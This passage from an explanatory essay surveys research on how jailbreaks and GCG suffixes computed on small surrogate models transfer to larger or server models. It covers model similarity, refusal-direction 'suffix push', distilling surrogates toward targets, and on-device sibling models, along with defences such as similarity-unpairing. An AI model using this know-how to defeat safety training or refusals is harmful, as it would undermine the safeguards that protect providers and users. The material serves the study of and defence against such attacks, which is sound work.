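Aligned gradients still need an explanation, even though developers train their models separately. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that different models tend to learn similar "non-robust features", which are patterns that help predict the right label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse.

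Suppose two firms train spam filters on different mail, but in both collections genuine mail often ends with two spaces and spam never does. Both filters may learn to treat the two spaces as a sign of genuine mail, because the pattern helps them sort mail. If they do, a sender who discovers this on one filter can add two spaces to get spam past the other, even if the filters have quite different designs. Anyone can fake the pattern, and readers don't notice it.

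### Shared inputs and private activations

Two models can give the same output for every input and still store information differently. For example, two assistants might decide whether to refuse a request by computing its sweetness and its length, but store these two numbers in opposite orders. Rewording the request affects both assistants equally. But an attacker who directly raises the first stored number changes the sweetness in one assistant and the length in the other.

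*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves this point for a simple pair of networks, then tests it on real models. Its attacks directly alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, rather than its input. They worked on the image classifiers and language models they were computed for but did not transfer to others.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the work, uses the same idea to explain why picture jailbreaks have rarely transferred between models that read both pictures and text. Text reaches every model in much the same form, but each model converts pictures into activations with its own component, so a picture acts more like a direct change to the activations. In the paper's experiments, attacks on activations did transfer between such models when their internal representations were similar enough.

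A suffix is ordinary input, so it avoids this obstacle, but many fail to transfer. The same text can produce different internal representations in different models, and some pairs of models differ more than others.

### Measuring the strength of a jailbreak

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tests whether these differences predict transfer. It uses 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with half a billion to 70 billion parameters. Pairing each model as the source with every other model as the target gives 380 pairs.

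Every model received the same 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. The strategies included role-play, persuasive rewriting, simple ciphers and ready-made GCG suffixes. The researchers sampled ten replies to each prompt from each model, about 2 million in all, and a judge model scored each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful).

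They summarised the ten scores in two ways:

strength = average of the ten scores

success = highest of the ten scores

Suppose a jailbreak for the dessert assistant gets eight refusals, one vague recipe that scores 0.6 and one complete recipe that scores 1. Its strength is 0.16 and its success is 1. Such gaps are common in real models, where the ten replies to nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and the highest possible scores.

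Angell and colleagues measured a prompt's strength on the source model and its success on the target model. They counted the target as broken if the highest score in ten attempts was at least 0.5. This standard is generous because a prompt that rarely works can still pass. It suits an attacker who can keep trying, but not one whose account the provider may soon close.

### Measuring the similarity of two models

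The activations of two models cannot be compared number by number, because the models may store the same information in different places or have different numbers of activations. Angell and colleagues instead compared which prompts each model places close together. They recorded each model's activations on 10,000 harmless prompts, about four-fifths of the way through its layers, and listed the 100 nearest neighbours of every prompt. The similarity of two models is then:

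similarity = (neighbour links found in both models) / (neighbour links found in either model)

In an invented example with five prompts and one neighbour each, models X and Y mostly group the prompts by subject, while model Z groups them by phrasing.

| Prompt | Nearest in X | Nearest in Y | Nearest in Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I bake a cake? | bread | poem | train |
| Give me a bread recipe | cake | cake | bus |
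| How do I get there by train? | bus | bus | cake |
| Give me the bus times | train | train | bread |
| How do I write a cake poem? | cake | cake | cake |

X and Y have six distinct links in total and share four of them, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. X and Z have nine distinct links in total and share only the one from the poem to the cake, so their similarity is 1/9, or 0.11.

Each prompt has 100 neighbours, so two models that share n of them on average have a similarity of n / (200 − n). A similarity of 0.5, which pairs in the study rarely exceeded, means that the two models share about 67 of every 100 neighbours. Two lists of 100 drawn at random from 10,000 prompts would share about one prompt.

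Using harmless prompts prevents two models from looking similar merely because both refuse the same requests. However, the researchers chose the depth of four-fifths because it predicted transfer best, which may make the relationship look slightly stronger than it would on new models.

### What similarity predicts

Angell and colleagues measured transfer by how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts whether it breaks the target. They used AUROC, a standard statistic that gives the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that broke the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that didn't. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success on the target no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that it separates successes from failures perfectly.

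For example, suppose five prompts have strengths of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on the source, and only the first and third break the target. Pairing each success with each failure gives six comparisons. The success is stronger in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Highly similar models never showed weak transfer by this measure. Some less similar pairs showed strong transfer and others showed weak transfer. High similarity therefore seems to be enough for a jailbreak's strength on one model to carry over to the other, but it isn't necessary. Less similar models may sometimes show strong transfer because some jailbreaks work on almost any model, which would raise their AUROC.

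The AUROC shows how useful the source is for choosing among prompts. A high value does not mean that attacks usually succeed, because the target's defences determine how many prompts work. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts break a target, and they are the ten strongest on the source, the AUROC is 1, but an attacker who sent the 1,000 strongest prompts would fail 99% of the time.

The experiment also differs from the attack that concerns a phone's owner. The researchers checked which prompts in a fixed collection worked on both models, but did not compute new attacks on the source model. A suffix that GCG computes on a small model can depend on that model's peculiarities in a way that a role-play script does not.

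*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a later version of the paper, adds that jailbreaks that give the model a persona transferred far more often than ciphers. The researchers think that natural-language attacks exploit representations the models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) noted that a model may not understand a request with its vowels removed, so a cipher could also fail on a weaker model for that reason alone.

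*One Leak Away* (2025) finds a related pattern among models fine-tuned from the same original. Using only the original model's activations, the researchers predicted whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version they hadn't used to build the predictor. For versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the predictions were right at least about 75% of the time. The significance of that accuracy depends on how often the jailbreaks worked, since always predicting the more common outcome can also score well.

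### Pairs of unequal size

Of the 20 models that Angell and colleagues tested, eight have fewer than 5 billion parameters and six have 14 billion or more. This means that 48 of the 190 possible pairs match a small model with a large one, but the main analysis pools these with all the other pairs. It also averages the two directions of transfer, so it cannot show whether attacks transfer more easily from small models to large ones or from large models to small ones.

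Similarity tracked transfer much more closely when the researchers kept only the pairs in which both models had at least 14 billion parameters. They interpret this as a sign that the relationship strengthens as models grow. Most of the scatter therefore comes from pairs with at least one smaller model, which include every pair with a phone-sized one. This makes similarity a less reliable guide to whether an attack computed on a phone or laptop will work on another model.

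The closer fit among large models is based on only 15 pairs. In four of these, both models come from the same family, and Angell said in his talk that models from the same family were generally more similar than models from different families. A few closely related pairs could account for much of the trend, and family membership could affect transfer in ways that the similarity measure does not capture.

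A listener at the talk proposed a harder case, a Llama model before and after refusal training. The two versions would have nearly the same representations of harmless prompts but respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell replied that harmless prompts give a weaker measure of similarity, so a correlation found using them is a stronger result.

The listener's example also shows that averaging the two directions can hide a difference between them. Jailbreaks that work on the trained model would nearly always work on the untrained one, which refuses little. But almost every harmful prompt would look strong on the untrained model, so a prompt's strength there would be of little use in predicting whether it could overcome the trained model's refusals.

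### Making a surrogate more like its target

A correlation between model similarity and attack transfer could have another cause, such as shared training data. To test whether increasing similarity improves transfer, Angell and colleagues used distillation to make surrogates more like their targets. They trained each surrogate to imitate its target using only the target's answers to harmless requests, while preserving the surrogate's own refusals.

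They did this for three pairs of models from different families. When Qwen2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the number of neighbours they shared rose from about 44 in every 100 to about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 when Qwen2.5 7B learned from Llama 3.1 8B and when Llama 3.2 3B learned from Qwen2.5 7B.

Transfer improved in all three pairs, both for the fixed collection of jailbreaks and for GCG suffixes computed on the surrogates. It improved at every minimum strength the researchers required on the surrogate, from 0.5 to 0.9. They plotted these gains but did not state their sizes in the text, so the change in transfer is harder to quantify than the change in similarity. They also report that the larger distilled surrogates produced much more transferable attacks than the originals had, which is less encouraging for an attacker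 with a small model.

This is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation, because the researchers changed the surrogate and left the target unchanged. But distillation changes more than the measured similarity. The surrogate may also adopt the target's style of answering or become better at the tasks that some jailbreaks involve. Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, while the gains in transfer followed a somewhat different pattern. The researchers think this is because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model.

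Selection could also account for part of the gain. At each stage, the researchers tested the prompts that were then strong on the surrogate. If distillation made the surrogate harder to jailbreak, fewer and better prompts would pass the threshold, and these might have worked on the target anyway. Testing the same set of prompts at every stage would rule this out. Training the surrogate on a third model's answers would show whether imitating the target in particular matters.

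In a control experiment, distillation within a model family, such as from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a 3-billion-parameter one, hardly changed the similarity. The researchers suggest that a small model's capacity limits how closely it can match a larger one. They also note that small models in a family have often already learned from a larger model or from the same data, so further distillation may add little.

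### Refusal direction and suffix push

Similarity between two models cannot explain why one suffix transfers between them and another, computed on the same surrogate, does not. Ball and colleagues looked for an explanation in how suffixes change a model's activations. They used GCG to compute 10,000 suffixes per model, 100 for each of 100 harmful questions. The models were Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B, the first two of which are small enough for a phone.

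Their analysis builds on work by Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found a direction in a model's activations that controls whether it refuses:

refusal direction v = average activations on harmful prompts − average activations on harmless prompts

Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. Ball and colleagues describe each suffix by two changes it causes. If a stands for the activations on the plain prompt and a′ for those on the prompt with the suffix, then:

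suffix push = (a · v) − (a′ · v)

orthogonal shift = length of the part of (a′ − a) at right angles to v

The dot product multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, which measures how far the activations point towards refusal. The push is how much that measure falls when the attacker adds the suffix. The orthogonal shift covers every other change in the activations.

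Suppose the dessert assistant had only two activations, averaging (5, 2) on dessert requests and (1, 2) on other cooking requests. Its refusal direction would be (4, 0). The table shows what two suffixes might do to one dessert request.

| Input | Activations | Measure of refusal | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | (5, 3) | 20 | none | none |
| With suffix A | (2, 7) | 8 | 12 | 4 |
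| With suffix B | (5, 8) | 20 | 0 | 5 |

Both suffixes move the activations by a total distance of 5, but only suffix A moves them away from refusal.

### Which suffixes transfer

Ball and colleagues first studied transfer between prompts on the same model, by trying each suffix on the 99 questions it was not computed for. They also tested a simpler explanation, that a suffix works on a second question because the two questions are similar in meaning. The next table converts their results into the factor by which the odds of success multiply when each feature, considered alone, rises by one standard deviation.

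| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 3.6 | 13.3 | 35.2 | 17.6 |
| Orthogonal shift | 2.9 | 4.2 | 12.7 | 1.1 |
| Similarity of the two questions | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

Suffix push was the best predictor on every model. The similarity of the questions explained far less, at most 4.8% of the variation in success. This is compatible with the findings about similar models, because the researchers here compared two questions inside one model, while Angell and colleagues compared how two models arrange the same prompts.

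The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. When all the features were analyzed together, a larger shift was associated with more success on Qwen and Llama 3.2 but less on Vicuna and Llama 2. In the same analysis, questions that activated the refusal direction more strongly without a suffix were harder to jailbreak on every model, although this effect was not statistically significant on Llama 3.2. The features together explained 69% of the variation in success on Qwen but only 19% on Llama 3.2, the smallest of the four models.

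Measuring a large push away from refusal is also partly just measuring that the refusal failed. To test whether the push causes success, the researchers changed GCG's loss to favour suffixes with a larger push and ran the search on Llama 3.2 for 20 questions. At the best of six settings, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. In a smaller test, favouring the orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%, or from 29 successes to 53. The gains are in the expected direction but small, and picking the best of six settings tends to exaggerate them. At some settings, the modified search did worse than the original.

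Rewording the questions had a weak effect too. Versions that activated the refusal direction more were slightly harder to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

The researchers then tried suffixes from Llama 3.2 on Qwen. Suffixes with a larger push were again more successful, which suggests that the same mechanism operates when a suffix is used on another model. This finding offers limited help to someone attacking a server model, because measuring the push requires the model's activations. An attacker can measure it on the surrogate, but the same suffix may push the target much less.

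### Why an easy target may be a poor surrogate

When Ball and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5 3B, many suffixes worked on many questions, but few did on Llama 3.2 1B, even though Llama is a third of the size. Llama was also the more useful surrogate, because suffixes computed on it transferred to Qwen better than suffixes computed on Qwen transferred to Llama. Transfer from Qwen to Llama succeeded so rarely that the researchers could find no significant predictors of success. They left out questions that the target answered without a suffix, so the difference is not due to Qwen answering more plain requests.

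One explanation is that a suffix has to be stronger to break a well-defended model. Suppose each suffix is equally strong against two models, and the first model stops refusing at a strength of 3 and the second at 9. Every suffix that breaks the second model then also breaks the first. A suffix with a strength of 5 breaks only the first, and the attacker couldn't tell from results on the first model that it would fail on the second.

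But we can't conclude from a single pair of models that Llama is the better surrogate, because reversing the direction of transfer changes both the surrogate and the target. The same asymmetry would appear if the two surrogates were equally good and Qwen were easier to break. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test suffixes from both surrogates on a third model.

Biswas and colleagues' results allow such a comparison for two larger surrogates, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. Ball and colleagues class Llama 2 as the harder of the two families to jailbreak. Suffixes from the two surrogates worked about equally often on GPT-3.5 and on Mistral 7B, so the better-defended surrogate had no clear advantage. However, its suffixes had succeeded on Llama 2 itself only about a fifth of the time, so most had never overcome its refusals. Those that succeeded there might transfer better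 than the average for all Llama 2 suffixes.

A strongly defended surrogate is also harder to use, as the failed searches by Meade and colleagues show. The attacker's success would depend on whether better transfer made up for having fewer working suffixes.

Image classifiers provide a cleaner comparison. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained two versions of each of four small classifiers, one normally and one with adversarial training on attacked images. They then used each version to compute attack images and tested these on the same larger classifiers. The table gives the larger classifiers' average accuracy on the attacked images. Lower accuracy means the attack transferred better.

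| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Normally trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Normally trained | 48.1% | 32.9% |

The adversarially trained surrogates produced better attacks on both kinds of target, by 35 percentage points on the adversarially trained targets and 6 on the normally trained ones. Because the targets stay the same within each column, the difference must come from the surrogates. The size of the advantage depends heavily on how the target was trained.

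Awad and colleagues also examined which pixels influenced the classifiers most. For a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained version of one classifier relied on the head, body and legs, while the normally trained version relied more on feather texture and the background. An attack that disrupts the animal's shape should affect more models, because most of them use that shape.

This complicates the explanation based on non-robust features. Attacks from normally trained surrogates worked better on normally trained targets than on adversarially trained ones, as expected if the targets shared those features and adversarial training removed them. But attacks from adversarially trained surrogates worked better than those from normally trained surrogates, even on normally trained targets. Models seem to share some robust features too, and a strong enough attack can exploit them. The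 attacker in these tests could change each pixel by up to 16 of its 255 brightness levels, and a smaller limit would leave less room for such attacks.

The advantage of adversarial training did not extend to closely related models. Attacks built on normally trained surrogates also transferred well to larger models of the same design, such as from EfficientNet-B0 (5.3 million parameters) to EfficientNet-B7 (66.7 million). In image classifiers, a small surrogate can be effective against a target more than ten times its size when the two process images in similar ways. This agrees with what Angell and colleagues found about similar language models.

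The image results are only indirect evidence about Llama and Qwen. Adversarial training uses attacked inputs, which a chat model's safety training doesn't have to include. The image attacks also only had to produce a wrong label, not a usable harmful answer. A direct test would be to adversarially train one copy of a small chat model, leave another copy unchanged, and try attack suffixes from each on the same larger models.

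## When a provider publishes a small version of its own server model

A sibling model is a small model that a provider derives from its own server model or trains alongside it. Attacks tend to transfer better between similar models, so a sibling on a customer's phone could be an unusually good surrogate for the server model. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) tested this on image classifiers, not language models, in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. Compressed copies of a server model made the server model far easier to attack. Siblings with a different design helped little more than a model the attacker could train alone, and sometimes less. The language models on current phones look more like siblings with a different design, as far as their developers have described them.

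### Attacking with and without the sibling

Hong and colleagues define the danger by comparing two games. In Game A, the provider trains a server model and lets the attacker query it. The attacker takes an ordinary image, alters it slightly with the help of those queries, and wins if the server model mislabels the result. In Game B, the provider also makes a small version for devices and gives the attacker its weights. The attacker still has to fool the server model, and only queries to that model count towards the cost. The harm done by publishing is then:

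vulnerability increase = P(attacker wins Game B) − P(attacker wins Game A)

If an attack succeeds 30% of the time without the small model and 90% with it, the increase is 60 percentage points. The researchers also compare the number of queries, because the small model can let an attack use fewer queries without making it succeed more often. The success rate cannot rise much if attackers already fool the server model nearly every time.

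The provider could keep the increase at zero without making either model robust, by training the small model on different data, with a different design and a separate training system. An attacker could have trained such a model too, so publishing it would give attackers no extra help. Hong and colleagues reject this solution as impractical because the provider would have to do everything twice, and small models trained from scratch are often less accurate than ones derived from a large model.

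Some attackers compute the altered image entirely on the sibling and send no queries beforehand. For these attacks, the researchers measure how much of a direct attack's effect survives the transfer:

relative fooling rate = (server model's loss of accuracy on images computed on the sibling) / (its loss of accuracy on images computed on the server model itself)

In one test, the server model labelled 92% of ordinary images correctly. Projected gradient descent, run directly on the server model, lowered its accuracy by 92 points, to zero. Images made by running the same attack on a distilled version lowered the server model's accuracy by 70 points. The relative fooling rate, which is the drop through the small model divided by the drop from the direct attack, was therefore 0.76. A weaker, single-step attack lowered accuracy by 61 points when run directly and by 12 through the distilled version,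 a rate of 0.20. A rate of 1 means only that an attack lowers accuracy as much through the small model as it does directly. The single-step attack had a rate of about 1 through a quantized copy, yet the server model still labelled about a third of the images correctly.

### Near-copies and more distant siblings

The experiments covered 19 pairs of models and six ways of making the small one. The images came from CIFAR10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In the query attack, the attacker estimated the server model's gradient from its confidence scores, using the surrogate's gradient as a guide, and gave up on an image after 4,000 queries. The table shows the results for a CIFAR10 server model that uses the ResNet50 design.

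| Surrogate | Attack success | Average queries | Difference from the attacker's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 3,047 | −54 points |
| ResNet50 that the attacker trains alone | 82% | 864 | 0 |
| Quantized copy of the server model | 100% | 14 | +18 |
| Pruned copy of the server model | 100% | 15 | +18 |
| ResNet18 distilled from the server model | 85% | 752 | +3 |
| NASNet distilled from the server model | 62% | 1,713 | −20 |
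| NASNet trained from scratch | 67% | 1,486 | −15 |
| MobileNetV2 trained from scratch | 87% | 656 | +5 |
| SqueezeNet trained from scratch | 67% | 1,508 | −15 |

The attack took 14 queries with a quantized or pruned copy, the same number as with the server model itself. Quantization to 8 bits changes each weight slightly, and the researchers pruned only about half the weights, so both copies kept nearly the same gradients as the original.

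Distillation added little. The distilled ResNet18's success rate was 3 points higher than that of the attacker's own model, but the latter varied by about 7 points between runs. The two NASNet rows compare models of the same design, which isolates the effect of distillation, and the distilled version was slightly less useful to the attacker. A student model learns to give the same answers as its teacher but can compute them differently.

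The query averages seem to count each failed attack as 4,000 queries. If so, failures account for 600 of the distilled ResNet18's average of 752 queries, and a successful attack took about 180. The same calculation gives about 180 queries per successful attack with the attacker's own model and 600 with no surrogate, so even an unrelated surrogate saved many queries.

On ImageNet, attacks using a quantized copy again succeeded 100% of the time, with about 12 queries. Attacks using siblings with new designs succeeded 54% to 57% of the time, well below the 87% that attackers reached with a ResNet50 they had trained themselves. But those attackers knew the server model's design and had its training images, which real attackers may not. The evidence on pruned ImageNet models is less clear, because one of the paper's tables lists about 600 queries for a pruned copy, with wide variation between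 runs, and another lists 12.

### When a smaller model is still a near-copy

A small version of the server model can help an attacker almost as much as an exact copy, even when it is much smaller. Hong and colleagues tested a "once-for-all" network, from which a developer can extract smaller working networks without further training. Attacks using each of six such networks succeeded against the full network 98% to 100% of the time, with 22 to 122 queries on average. Attacks using an unrelated MobileNetV2 succeeded 67% of the time and needed about 1,388 queries.

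The researchers also trained a copy of the CIFAR10 server model for another 200 passes through the data, as many as the original training had used. The attack still succeeded, and the average number of queries rose only from 20 to 70. A developer who starts from the server model's weights may therefore end up with a near-copy even after a lot of extra training.

The cosine similarity between the two classifiers' input gradients best predicted the danger. Similarity of outputs and of activations predicted it less well, although the researchers compared activations number by number, which is less reliable than Angell and colleagues' comparison of neighbours.

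### Two commercial services

Hong and colleagues also tested two services that train a server model and a device model for a customer. On Amazon's SageMaker Edge, the two models were functionally identical, although the device version used different software libraries and quantization. Attacks through the device model succeeded nearly every time with fewer than 20 queries. A customer who relied on the service's default tools would have unintentionally given attackers a functional copy of the server model.

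Google's AutoML gave a very different result. Because the device model came in the TensorFlow Lite format, the researchers had to build an approximate version of it to compute gradients. Query attacks guided by this version succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 23% for an attacker with no surrogate and 29% to 35% for an attacker who trained a separate model. The single-step transfer attack improved, with a relative fooling rate of 0.14 instead of 0.03 to 0.05, but the stronger transfer attack did not.

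AutoML's pair may still have been vulnerable despite those low rates. The cloud service accepted only images with whole-number pixel values, so rounding may have erased some of the attacker's small changes. The attacker's approximate model may also have lost accuracy in the conversion, and a sibling is less useful to an attacker who can't reconstruct it accurately. Liu, Li and colleagues have since published a better conversion tool.

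### Training the sibling to be a worse surrogate

To reduce the danger without a second training system, Hong and colleagues propose similarity-unpairing. The provider trains the small model a little further with two goals, to keep labelling images correctly and to make its gradients point in different directions from the server model's:

loss = classification loss + λ × similarity of the two models' input gradients

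λ sets the weight of the second goal. In a first test on a full-size copy of the CIFAR10 server model, the best λ cut the attacker's success rate from 100% to 15% and lowered the copy's accuracy by one point, to 91%. When λ was ten times smaller, the attack still succeeded every time, and when it was ten times larger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time and accuracy fell to 72%.

The 15% is lower than the 28% that attackers reached with no surrogate because the altered copy misled them. An attacker who noticed this would stop using the copy, so the defence cannot push the risk below what the attacker could achieve by other means, and 15% is too low an estimate of the remaining risk.

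The results were weaker for models the researchers had also shrunk. The paper's abstract and introduction give different figures for the improvement, so the next table uses the detailed CIFAR10 results. In each row, the researchers shrank the model before applying the defence.

| Sibling | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized ResNet50 | 100% | 74% | 91% | 91% |
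| Pruned ResNet50 | 100% | 81% | 88% | 91% |
| Distilled ResNet18 | 85% | 43% | 88% | 84% |
| Distilled NASNet | 62% | 78% | 82% | 88% |
| MobileNetV2 | 89% | 75% | 93% | 92% |
| SqueezeNet | 67% | 73% | 89% | 87% |

For the two near-copies, the defence reduced the attacker's success rate to roughly the 82% achievable with the attacker's own model, which is the best result a provider could expect. On ImageNet, however, attacks through the treated copies still succeeded 97% to 99% of the time and took 5 to 18 times as many queries as before. The researchers suggest that longer training would help.

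With distilled models, the defence made query attacks more successful in five of six tests. The researchers tried three versions on each of two students, applying the defence to the teacher before distillation, during distillation, or to the student afterwards. The student became more accurate in those five tests and less accurate in the sixth, where the defence worked. The extra training may have made the students imitate the server model more closely, outweighing the penalty on similarity. The paper nevertheless describes all three versions as able to reduce vulnerability.

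An attacker might also be able to undo the treatment. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine transfer attacks, including LGV, which trains the surrogate further before computing the attack. On CIFAR10, the best-defended surrogate was of little use to most of the attacks, which lowered ordinary classifiers' accuracy by at most 27 points. LGV lowered it by 90 points with the same surrogate. They believe the extra training removed the surrogate's defences. Their surrogates had received other kinds of defensive training, so LGV still needs to be tested against similarity-unpairing.

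Hong and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the server model. This cut the success rate of an attacker with a quantized copy from 100% to 64%, but it also cut the server model's accuracy from 91% to 80%. The copy still helped, since an attacker without a surrogate succeeded only 23% of the time.

### How phone models relate to their server models

Apple has published the most detail about a pair of server and on-device language models, in its report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). The server model is a mixture of experts, which contains many alternative blocks of weights and uses only a few of them for each token. The on-device model is dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every token.

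| | On-device model, 2025 | Server model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Dense, about 3 billion parameters | Mixture of experts, in parallel tracks |
| Main text training | About 14 trillion tokens | 13.4 trillion tokens |
| Image component | 300 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
| Later training | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning from human feedback | The same two stages |
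| Compression | 2 bits per weight | About 3.6 bits per weight |

The on-device model learned from a larger teacher that was separate from the server model. Apple made this teacher by expanding the small model into a mixture of 64 experts and training it on another trillion tokens, then used it to teach the small model during the last tenth of the small model's training. The on-device and server models seem to have more in common in their data, which Apple describes together. The report also describes a single tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. A shared tokenizer would help an attacker, because a suffix computed on the on-device model would reach the server model as the same sequence of tokens.

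The 2025 pair resembles the case in the image experiments where the sibling had a new design and was trained on similar data. Such siblings helped attackers about as much as the attackers' own model did, or less.

The 2026 models may be closer to one another. Apple writes that its two on-device and three server models shared "a common initial foundation" before it specialised them. If they started from the same weights, the image results give some reason for concern, because copies remained excellent surrogates even after a lot of further training. But the phrase could mean only that the models share data and an early training recipe. Simon (2026) independently examined the larger phone model in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* and found that Apple's public account of it fits in three sentences. Apple promised a technical report with more detail.

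Apple's phone models are also related to Google's server models. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), Apple's vice-president for AI, Amar Subramanya, said that Apple had refined four of the five models using outputs from Google's Gemini models. The four include both on-device models. An iPhone's model could therefore partly imitate Gemini, and perhaps be a better surrogate for it than one would expect of an Apple model.

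The evidence on distillation is mixed, so it is hard to predict whether learning from Gemini's outputs matters. Distillation added little in Hong and colleagues' image tests, but it improved transfer when Angell and colleagues trained language models to imitate targets from other families. One possible reason is that the students and teachers in the image tests had learned from the same images, which left less for the students to learn from the teachers, while models from different companies differ more to begin with.

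The lineage of Google's phone model, Gemini Nano, is less well documented. *On-Device Language Models* describes Nano as distilled from larger Gemini models, but that account dates from 2024. It doesn't establish how closely today's Nano resembles today's Gemini server models, or whether they share a tokenizer or safety training.

Quantization alone cannot make the largest server models small enough for a phone. A model with 200 billion parameters would still take up 50 gigabytes at 2 bits per weight. A phone-sized version has to be smaller in other ways too, so it is unlikely to be an almost exact copy. If the server model is already small, however, a provider could run nearly the same weights on the server and the phone.

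Safety filters may resemble the models in the image experiments more closely than chat models do. Hong and colleagues give the example of a company that checks uploads for sexual images on its servers and puts the same filter on phones to save bandwidth and protect privacy. An attacker could then study the phone's copy until they found an image that passed. An attacker could do the same with a classifier that checks a language model's prompts or replies. Apple says it uses "guardrail models" for different languages, but does not say in its announcement whether the same ones run on phones and servers.

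### The closest tests with language models

Several studies have computed attacks on one member of an open model family and tried them on a larger one. The models in each pair are loosely related, since the same developer made both.

Attack transfer ranged from nearly complete among the Vicuna models to almost none between two sizes of Llama 2, so knowing that two models are from the same family is not enough to predict how well attacks will transfer between them.

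None of these studies tested the case that should worry a provider, in which an attacker uses the provider's own phone model to attack its closed server model, so they provide no success rate for it.

A direct test could follow the design of the image study. Researchers would use the same method to compute attacks on the provider's phone model and on an unrelated open model of similar size and strength, then try both attacks on the server model. They would also try the best attack that needs no surrogate. The difference in success between the phone model's attack and the better of the other two would measure how much publishing the phone model had helped attackers.

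### What one more small model adds

Attackers can already download many capable language models, so a sibling increases the risk only if it does something those models cannot:

added risk = attacker's best success with the sibling − attacker's best success without it

In the CIFAR10 results, a quantized copy adds 72 points for an attacker who would otherwise have no surrogate, but only 18 for one who could train their own. A distilled NASNet adds 34 points for the first attacker and nothing for the second, who would do better with their own surrogate. The gain here depends more on what the attacker could do without the sibling than on which sibling is published. Hong and colleagues advise treating any server model as insecure if an efficient version of it has already been published. Their results support this for near-copies, but much less for distilled or newly designed siblings.

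A sibling language model may add little for attackers because they have many substitutes. Apple's 2025 report says that its on-device model matches or surpasses open models of comparable size, so attackers already had models of roughly similar ability. Gemma 4, a close relative of the next Gemini Nano, is open, so anyone can download it without needing a phone. An attacker can also make a surrogate more similar to its target by training it on the target's harmless answers, as Angell and colleagues did, although a provider may notice or limit the queries this requires.

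However, ability is a poor measure of similarity, because two models can score equally well on tests while differing in their data, tokenizer and safety training. These differences may determine whether a suffix transfers. The comparison with image classifiers could also understate what a sibling adds. In that comparison, the attacker's own model had the same design and training images as the server model, but nobody outside a company can train on its private data. In the AutoML test, where the server model's design was unknown, the attackers' own models raised success by only 6 to 12 points.

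Attackers can also use methods that need no surrogate, such as Hofer and colleagues' TAP injections, which worked on GPT-5 about 5% of the time. If attacks developed on a small version of GPT-5 transferred to the server model 4% of the time, they would succeed less often than TAP. They could still help by working on different tasks, or by sparing the attacker the repeated failures on the server that lead to a ban.

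Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to study the related question of what a provider loses by disclosing only whether it has defended its image classifier against attack, without releasing any weights. They first measured how well attacks transferred, using 181 models. On average, attackers did best with a defended surrogate against a defended target and an undefended surrogate against an undefended target.

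This conflicts with Awad and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained surrogates work better on both kinds of target. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests on CIFAR10, attacks from undefended surrogates lowered the accuracy of undefended targets by 71 points on average, while attacks from defended surrogates lowered it by at most 22 points. The difference may be due to the limit on pixel changes, which was 16 brightness levels for Awad and colleagues but 8 on CIFAR10 and 4 on ImageNet for Fenaux and colleagues. A provider cannot assume that a small version of its model will be a poor surrogate because it is poorly defended.

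The next table shows the percentage of ImageNet pictures mislabelled under one of the nine attacks.

| | Provider's model is undefended | Provider's model is defended |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses an undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Attacker uses a defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the provider announces that its model is defended, the attacker chooses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. If the provider keeps its choice secret, its best strategy is to use an undefended model 21.5% of the time, at random. The attacker then cannot be sure of choosing a matching surrogate, and the expected error rate falls by 0.34 points to 36.07%. Across the 18 combinations of nine attacks and two image collections, disclosure raised the expected error rate by 0.02 to 1.04 points in 11 and made no difference in the other seven.

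Having a suitable surrogate helped attackers far more than being told which kind to use. When Fenaux and colleagues restricted attackers to undefended surrogates, the expected error rate fell by 12.58 points on CIFAR10 and 4.22 on ImageNet. If language models behave similarly, a provider deciding whether to publish a small version of its server model should worry less about what the release reveals and more about whether attackers already have a surrogate that fails in the same way as the server model.

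Each update to a phone's model may give attackers another model related to the server model, and attackers can use several surrogates at once when searching for an attack. Hong and colleagues studied the release of a single small model and leave open whether a series of slightly different versions would make the server model easier to attack or would defeat similarity-unpairing.

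## What the findings mean for putting small models on devices

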